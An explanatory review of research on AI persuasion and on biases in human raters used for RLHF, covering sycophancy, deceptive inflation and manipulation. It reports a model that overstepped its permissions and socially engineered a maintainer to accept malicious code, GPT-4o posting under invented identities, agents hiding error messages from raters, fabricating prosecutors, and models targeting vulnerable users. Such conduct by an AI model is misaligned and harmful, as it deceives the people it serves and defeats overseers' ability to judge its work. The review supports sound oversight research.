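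*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, far below what psychologists call a small effect, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

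Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an overtly persuasive conversation. This seems right for voters. However, the small figure combines how often the policy came up with how much the chatbot's arguments moved people when it did, and someone who never asks about economic policy never sees the arguments. The result is therefore good evidence that covert persuasion in everyday use had little effect on views of this policy, but much weaker evidence that people resist a covert argument once they are reading it.

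Tadepalli's evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns experimented with chatbots that text voters. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also observes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weaker, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect an election.

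Tadepalli also gives foreign influence campaigns as an example. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns described five, all from 2024 or earlier, and none got above the second step of a six-step scale of reach. They failed, again, because they did not find an audience.

Linch argues that experiments may understate what models can do, since researchers have to follow ethical rules that a real manipulator would ignore. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's written arguments with those of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then had GPT-4o post on the forum itself without telling its users. The model invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, and reached about the 98th percentile at changing minds. The two measures also differ in other ways,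 so the gap can't be attributed to the lying alone. Linch still thinks that AI's overall persuasive ability in the world is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. This is a real but limited saving. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that attention is a barrier and that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that people may talk to AI many times, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

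So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The sceptics mainly argue that people won't listen, and Kalla's overt conversation had a large effect on those who did. Some people have to listen because it is their job, including overseers such as the maintainers who decide which code an open-source project accepts. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that tried to persuade one such maintainer to accept malicious code in the summer of 2026. The model was working on a cybersecurity challenge when it went beyond what it had permission to do and used social engineering (manipulating people to get round security).

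### What carries over to raters

None of these experiments had participants act as raters, so applying the results to raters is an inference. It is reasonable on the point the sceptics think matters most, because a rater, like a laboratory participant, has to read the answer and respond to it, whereas people can ignore a campaign text. The effects fade within months, but by then the rater's verdict is already in the training data. Of Kalla's two figures, the one for the overt conversation is therefore probably the closer guide to a rater's situation, although it too concerns a policy.

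The difference in task is the main reason to doubt that these findings apply to raters, who judge quality and fact more often than policy. Someone who moves ten points on a tax proposal after hearing new arguments may not have made a mistake, but a rater who comes to accept a wrong date or a faulty proof has. Raters can sometimes look things up, which should limit the damage. The conspiracy experiments come closest to this kind of judgment, and in them arguments for the false position were as persuasive as arguments for the true one. But Costello and colleagues deliberately chose participants who were unsure. A rater who knows the subject well should be harder to persuade, while one assigned work outside their expertise may be in much the same position as those participants.

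Two differences suggest smaller effects on raters. First, many raters only read a finished answer, and in the 2025 experiments a 200-word written message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This difference disappears when an overseer asks a model to defend its work, since that is a conversation. Second, the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not, so the figures show how persuasive a model can be under that instruction rather than how persuasive a typical answer is.

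When a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one and both are equally convincing, their persuasive effects should roughly cancel out, and the choice will rest on whatever else the rater knows or can check. The wrong answer has an advantage when it is more persuasive, for instance because it contains more claims. Even then, a ten-point shift would change few verdicts among raters who were already nearly certain and many among those who could have gone either way, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of false approvals.

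## What sways raters besides whether an answer is right?

Several researchers have studied people who score answers, label texts or choose the better of two replies, which is close to a rater's job. Most changed one thing the person saw, such as an accompanying argument or the tone of the answer, and checked whether the verdict changed. Some of the influences they found lead to mistakes, while others reflect tastes that a rater is entitled to have.

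### An argument attached to the answer

A rationale is a written argument for or against an answer, shown to the person judging that answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rationales change judgments of common sense, where ordinary people are as expert as anyone. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote one argument for this answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and one against it (people in many households share bedrooms).

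The researchers took 100 questions from two standard test sets, one about social situations and one about everyday facts. For each question, they used the right answer and one wrong answer. Online workers read each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 judgments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study led by Palta, in which right answers averaged 4.1 on the social questions and 4.4 on the everyday ones, while wrong answers averaged 2.3 and 2.4. The table shows how far the arguments moved these averages.

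| Argument shown | Right answer, social | Right answer, everyday | Wrong answer, social | Wrong answer, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguing for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but arguing for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues explain the drop with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If someone bothers to argue that a dropped glass could plausibly break, the listener may infer that the speaker considers this no more than plausible. The rating scale may have encouraged this reading, because its middle point was labeled "plausible" and the right answers started above 4.

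The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The ratings without arguments came from different people at an earlier date, so some of the change could also reflect a difference between the two groups. Less careful raters, for example, would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. But raters gave wrong answers even lower ratings when they read arguments against them, which carelessness would not explain. Seventeen language models also read the same arguments, and on average they rated right answers higher when they read an argument in favour. This makes an AI rater a poor guide to how people will react to an argument.

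For rating, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers matters more than either score. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.9 points higher on the everyday ones. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap shrank to about one point on both. Chatbots often defend their answers, so a rater may find it harder to choose between two answers than if they came without arguments. On the social questions, wrong answers with an argument for them averaged slightly higher (2.81) than right answers with an argument against them (2.72).

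Not all of these changes in score were mistakes. The wrong answers were unlikely but not impossible, so a rater who learns of a circumstance in which one would be true has some reason to raise its score. Lowering the score of a right answer because somebody defended it is harder to justify.

### A verdict suggested in advance

Raters sometimes see the AI's own verdict before giving theirs. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and chose from 20 labels for each, covering matters such as whether family and friends had influenced the speaker's health decisions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

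When people labeled excerpts alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the same excerpts. When other people saw GPT-4's proposals first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of the proposed labels, depending on how the interface presented them. All five people agreed with a proposed label 8% of the time when working alone and 28% to 38% after seeing the proposals.

The people who saw suggestions would not have looked careless to a manager. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for people working alone, although some of the extra time went to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else and reported more confidence in their work.

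One group saw a list headed "Suggested tags:" and another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:". Naming the AI made little difference. Agreement was between 81% and 87% in both groups, and the groups found the suggestions about equally helpful. People who didn't see the AI label may have guessed that software had produced the list, which would have made the two conditions more alike than they look. The heading also didn't include any information about how often the suggestions might be wrong.

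This kind of influence can make a model look better than it is, because developers often use human labels as the answer key when testing models. A common test score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the key confirms, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

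Suppose GPT-4 gives a certain label to 20 excerpts. People working without seeing GPT-4's labels give it to 14 excerpts, including 8 of GPT-4's 20. With their labels as the answer key, GPT-4's precision is 8/20, or 0.40, its recall is 8/14, or 0.57, and its F1 is 0.47. Another group labels the same excerpts after seeing GPT-4's suggestions and gives the label to 23, including 17 of GPT-4's 20. With this group's labels as the answer key, precision is 0.85, recall is 0.74 and F1 is 0.79. GPT-4's labels haven't changed, but its scores are higher because the second group's labels agree with them more.

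These invented counts reproduce the scores Schroeder and colleagues found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Meta's Llama, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned from the conversations. Unaided people found 4 excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

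It is hard to know whether the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective and unaided people often disagreed with one another. Unaided people had to remember 20 labels, so some may have missed one that a suggestion would have pointed out. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with unaided people, so the two models may apply the labels in a similar way that differs from how people do. Either way, a score of 0.79 is not evidence that GPT-4 labels text as people would on their own. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where the sentences did have correct labels, raters followed some of the AI's wrong ones.

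### A confident or chatty manner

The psychology of persuasion predicts that a rater who cannot check an answer will be swayed by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed several models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one condition and in a cautious, uncertain way in another. Online workers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

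| Manner of the answer | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as hesitant ones, but the workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The hesitant answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 300 answers across all the styles they tested and already knew what they hoped to find. Still, the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily. Difficult vocabulary had much less effect than assertiveness on how many errors the workers marked.

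Another test suggests how tone could affect a judgment of fact. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some answers that belonged to a different question. This made the answers less relevant but didn't make their facts less accurate, yet the workers marked them down for factual accuracy too. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge the details. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students thought better of an article's reasoning when they trusted its source.

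Other workers gave each answer a single score for quality. Refusing to answer lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), although this could be partly because good answers sound more assured.

A friendly, conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual assumption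 that machines lack intuition and a human touch.

The experiment also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were given a button that checked the claim, which they either had to click before continuing or could click if they wanted to. The icon did not reduce trust, but checking the claim did. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, which could explain part of their lower trust. The icon result is more useful for rating, because a general reminder that AI makes mistakes is the easiest precaution for a developer to add to a rating page.

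### Length and formatting

Public comparison sites have the largest collections of human votes on AI answers, and their operators now routinely correct for style. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, began doing this in August 2024 with a method that LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, announced on its blog. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains how the method works.

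Arena's basic ranking gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The correction adds a term for style, changing the difference in strength from β_A − β_B to β_A − β_B + γz. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words matter more when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520. The fitted value of γ estimates how strongly greater length attracts votes, regardless of which model wrote the answer, and the strengths then reflect what remains after accounting for length. The method treats headings, bold text and lists the same way.

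After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, and several larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose. Length had the biggest effect. In a later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times that for headings, the most influential kind of formatting. Voters also slightly favoured a positive tone over a negative one, and emoji made almost no difference.

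The operators keep finding new influences on votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning one in ten of its ordinary chats into a comparison between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, perhaps because a similar style fitted the conversation better. Arena added corrections for both biases in May. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

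Some of these influences are more reasonable than others. There is no good reason to prefer an answer because it is on the left. A user may reasonably prefer a fast answer, although a developer can't judge the quality of the text from its speed. Length is harder to classify, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a longer answer may explain more. For instance, a model that writes out its reasoning step by step may produce a longer and better answer, and correcting for length would then unfairly lower the model's score.

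In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to change the style of answers without changing their content. They tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). The difference was especially large for jargon and vagueness, where reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

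So people don't seem to be drawn to padding itself, even though longer answers win more votes on Arena. This is most likely because longer answers on Arena usually contain more content, whereas the lengthened answers in the experiment made the same points in more words. That makes some of the preference for length legitimate. But the extra content isn't always true, and Arena voters who can't check it may reward it anyway, as participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have done.

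Lists were the exception among the five features. Reward models strongly preferred them but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so most people must have preferred them too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a weaker human preference for markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers that had the same content with and without markdown, and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the AI judges were biased and that markdown did not really make the answers easier to read. The gap suggests that these AI judges are poor stand-ins for people, but two people and 30 pairs are too few to show that the formatting doesn't help readers.

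Raters can reasonably prefer an answer that clear headings make easier to read when a developer asks which of two correct answers people would rather use. They make an error if the headings also change their opinion of whether the answer is true, because the facts are the same in both versions. The misplaced answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters find it hard to judge readability and truth separately.

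A legitimate preference for clear layout can lead a rater to approve a wrong answer. Suppose a rater is comparing a neat answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine with a cramped answer that gives the right one. If the rater can't check the dose, layout may be the only difference they can judge confidently, and they will choose the wrong answer. If they record only a single overall score, the developer can't tell whether they chose based on the layout or the facts.

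### Agreement and flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its early assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

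This analysis shares a weakness with Arena's. An answer that matches the user's beliefs may be better in some way that none of the 23 features captures, and GPT-4's descriptions of the answers could be wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. Online workers, who could not look anything up, read a message from someone who believed a misconception and compared two replies. One reply agreed with the person and made a convincing case, while the other corrected them and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions. The easiest included the belief that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest included the belief that people share more genes with their siblings than with their parents.

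The sycophantic replies were unusually strong because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The result shows what can happen when a model is very good at defending a mistake, and ordinary flattery may be less persuasive. The workers also did not hold the misconception themselves, so the replies could not please them by agreeing, and the test mainly measured how well a false argument persuades an onlooker who can't check it.

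When the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the same replies, it preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

Later evidence suggests that people don't generally prefer flattery. To test sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They compared ordinary answers with versions that praised the user and agreed more. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If a developer replaces human raters with AI judges like these, the ratings could favour flattery more than people do.

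We would expect a result of about half if raters did not care either way, or if some liked the flattery and others found it irritating. With 100 questions, the true figure could be about ten percentage points higher or lower. Some of the rewritten answers were also very obvious flattery. One praised the user's "insightful" question and how perfectly exercise suits good health. A subtler answer that left the user's mistake uncorrected might have done better.

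These raters, too, were reading flattery meant for someone else, which is different from being flattered. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used sycophantic models themselves. In some of them, participants trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People have little reason to see bias in an answer that confirms what they already believe. Users also often get this kind of confirmation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than other people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

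Sycophancy is probably a bigger problem in feedback from users than in rankings by contractors, because a user who presses the thumbs-up button has usually written the prompt and may be the person the reply flatters. A contractor who ranks replies to a stranger's prompt is in the same position as Bharadwaj's onlookers. However, none of these studies compared the two groups' ratings of the same replies.

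## Why would training on human approval favour persuasive answers?

RLHF can strengthen any trait that wins raters' approval, including a confident manner or a well-made argument. Several research groups have analysed this mathematically under simplified assumptions, and their results help show when training should make a model more persuasive and when it should only improve its answers.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

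Most reward models use the formula behind Arena's ranking, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model gives a score, r, to each answer instead of each model, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

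The formula has no term for truth. Suppose raters respond to both an answer's quality, q, and how persuasively it argues, s. The answer's score is then r = q + w × s, where w is the weight raters give to persuasiveness. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns this whole sum. If w is 0.6, a plain right answer with q = 1 and s = 0 scores 1.0, while a persuasively argued wrong answer with q = 0 and s = 2 scores 1.2. Raters will choose the wrong answer 55% of the time, and the reward model will correctly predict this.

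To remove the effect of persuasiveness on raters' choices, a developer first has to estimate it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal problem, with answers as the treatments in a medical trial and the rater's choice as the outcome. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) takes the same view and warns that developers often collect preference data selectively, which makes causes harder to identify. If good answers are always persuasive and bad ones never are, no amount of such data can show whether raters preferred the quality or the persuasiveness. The data must also include correct answers that are plainly stated and wrong answers that are well defended.

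Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using a set of AI answers already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated a rater who cared about both traits and trained reward models on that rater's choices. When the traits were unrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly predicted 64.5% of choices on new pairs where the traits conflicted. When the traits were strongly correlated (0.9), accuracy on such pairs was 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would miss most of the problem. The correlation in the full set of answers was 0.63.

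A reward model trained on users' own prompts may also confuse what a user likes with what suits the question. Doctors, for example, tend to ask technical questions and to like technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying one trait of the answers at a time and assigning the answers to raters at random. For persuasion, that would mean showing raters right and wrong answers, both with and without a defence. Somebody must also know which answers are right without relying on the raters, or the developer cannot tell whether an answer is correct or just well argued.

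### Two ways to gain ten points

Learning to defend wrong answers can raise a model's approval as much as becoming more accurate. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of undefended wrong answers and 65% of well-defended wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and doesn't defend its errors gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% approval. If it learns to defend its errors well, approval rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 65% = 74%. Without defending its errors, it would have to be right 85% of the time to reach 74%.

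| Model | Answers that are right | Approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 64% | 25% |
| Defends its errors | 60% | 74% | 35% |
| More accurate | 85% | 74% | 8% |

A developer who sees only the approval figures cannot tell the last two models apart. Defending errors also reduces how much approval a model gains from accuracy. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 40 percentage points if the model had not defended it, but by only 15 if it had.

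Ease of learning partly determines which of the two improvements training produces. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and rewarded them almost entirely for raising an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Against a sceptical juror, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. As in the earlier persuasion experiments, the models were told to persuade, so the size of the increase is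 weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

### How a slight preference grows

Training can magnify even a slight preference among raters for persuasive answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which the developer maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's reward and k measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

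In the earlier example, the plain right answer scored 1.0 and the defended wrong one scored 1.2, and raters preferred the wrong answer only 55% of the time. If the original model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one otherwise, training with k = 10 raises the wrong answer's share to 45%, and k = 20 raises it to 86%.

Shapira and colleagues prove a rule that applies to any trait, not only sycophancy. Training makes a trait more common exactly when answers that have it carry a higher average weight than answers that lack it. An answer's weight is e^(k × r), where r is its reward and k is the strength of training. When training is gentle, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average weight, so a model could become more sycophantic even if the typical sycophantic answer scores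 poorly. This may matter for persuasion, because a rare but very convincing defence of a mistake could score higher than every honest correction.

To test how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy, while on the rest it reduced sycophancy. The net effect of training therefore depends on which questions users ask. A developer could subtract a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires a reliable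 way to detect such agreement, which is hard to build when the agreement consists of selective framing.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters can read a written answer in full, but assistants now also carry out tasks, and a rater may see only a log or summary of what the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF teaches a model when raters have only this partial view.

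In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees an error marks the assistant down, but a rater who sees nothing about the second program can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If the rater tends to assume the assistant never tried, hiding errors earns more reward than showing them.

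Their analysis compares how good a piece of work is with how good it looks to the rater. When it looks better than it is, the difference is an overestimate. When it looks worse, the difference is an underestimate. They define two kinds of failure, each relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the assistant's work looks better on average, and the rater's average overestimate is larger.
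- **Overjustification** means that the rater's average underestimate is smaller, but the work itself is worse. The assistant has given up some real value to make a good impression.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor is better informed, but planning would have been a better use of the hour.

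They prove that the behaviour with the highest apparent value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour doesn't have the highest apparent value. For any piece of work, apparent value minus true value equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, since one of the two is always zero. The same holds for averages. Switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises average apparent value and lowers average true value, so apparent value minus true value rises. This requires the average overestimate to rise or the average underestimate to fall. A rise in both the overestimate and apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a fall in both the underestimate and true value is overjustification.

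For example, suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 points but looks like 8 to the rater, and the best-looking behaviour is worth 6 but looks like 9. Training on approval favours the second, so the rater goes from underestimating the work by 2 points to overestimating it by 3, and both failures occur.

The theorem assumes a single rater with fixed values, who forms a belief about what happened in each piece of work, estimates its value from that belief, and chooses between pieces according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the training method wrongly treats the rater as having seen everything. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

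A more important assumption for persuasion is that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, so the assistant cannot simply tell the rater that all went well. The theorem therefore covers hiding and displaying evidence, but not argument. But the step that compares apparent with true value holds whatever causes the rater's mistake. The same reasoning applies if an eloquent defence makes a wrong answer look better than it is and the reward model learns to score answers by how they look.

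Scepticism alone does not solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant asks for a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects failure when there is no message teaches the assistant to produce the log anyway. In simulations of both examples, the trained assistant changed its behaviour at almost exactly the levels of trust that the theory predicted.

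### Modelling what the rater believes

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose treating a rater's approval as approval of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could take their approval as evidence that they valued grasping, and could then reward real grasps in training.

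Even if we know exactly what the rater believes, their feedback may not fully determine what they value. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values they place on these two cases, weighted by how likely they think each is. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined, and they show how to calculate it. When there is no ambiguity, the feedback determines the value of every course of action up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values.

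The researchers tried the method in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The tests used artificial raters whose beliefs the researchers had specified.

Nobody can write down a real rater's beliefs about everything an assistant might have done. Lang and Forré therefore suggest modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether a proof is correct, and using a language model to represent them. A developer might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that may share the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative. The proposal also requires raters to notice every kind of fault at least some of the time. If no rater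 ever spots a kind of fabricated statistic, their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind it.

### When a bias comes packaged with quality

Raters can also reinforce a trait that does not persuade them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point to two features of RLHF that make this possible. First, the model in training generates the answers that raters compare, so it influences its own training data. Second, a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If a model's best answers also promote a brand, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that promote the brand.

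Hahm and colleagues built a model that, on certain prompts, gave either good answers containing the word "AI" or poor answers without it. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers in place of human raters, and people in a survey chose similarly. After the model was trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, nearly all of its answers contained the word, compared with 19% before.

When GPT-4.1 judged answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers also amplified sexist messages, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation. A weak link between the keyword and answer quality was enough to amplify the keyword, but the effect disappeared when there was almost no link.

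The researchers tested several remedies. Outside reward models that had no preference for the keyword still made it more common, because the answers containing it really were better. Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features and repeated rounds of fresh rankings either failed or slowed the bias while also reducing the gains in quality. A method for detecting the problem picked up a real signal but raised too many false alarms to be practical.

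This model didn't need to be aware of its training, although the name "alignment tampering" suggests scheming. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise naturally. A confident tone could plausibly become linked to quality in this way, since capable models may sound sure of themselves when they are right. Training could then make the model sound equally sure when it is wrong, even if raters judged only accuracy.

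### When the answer changes the rater's standards

All of these models assume that raters have fixed values and can be mistaken only about the facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models people whose way of evaluating outcomes can change over time, including in response to what the AI does.

In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. Three exposures earn a total of +100, so an AI trained to maximise Bob's total ratings over three or more rounds will convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every best way of pursuing it makes that person's values develop differently than they would if the AI did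 nothing. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, maximising the ratings a person gives at the time creates this incentive over a long enough period whenever influencing the person would lead them to give higher average ratings than they could otherwise.

Shortening the period over which a system optimises reduces some kinds of influence but not all. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness, because raters judge an answer by the standards they hold after reading it. An answer that changes those standards in its own favour gains approval immediately. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative manner and hiding information could all do this.

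People also differ in how easily an AI can influence them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to target vulnerable users for manipulation, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, while behaving well with everyone else.

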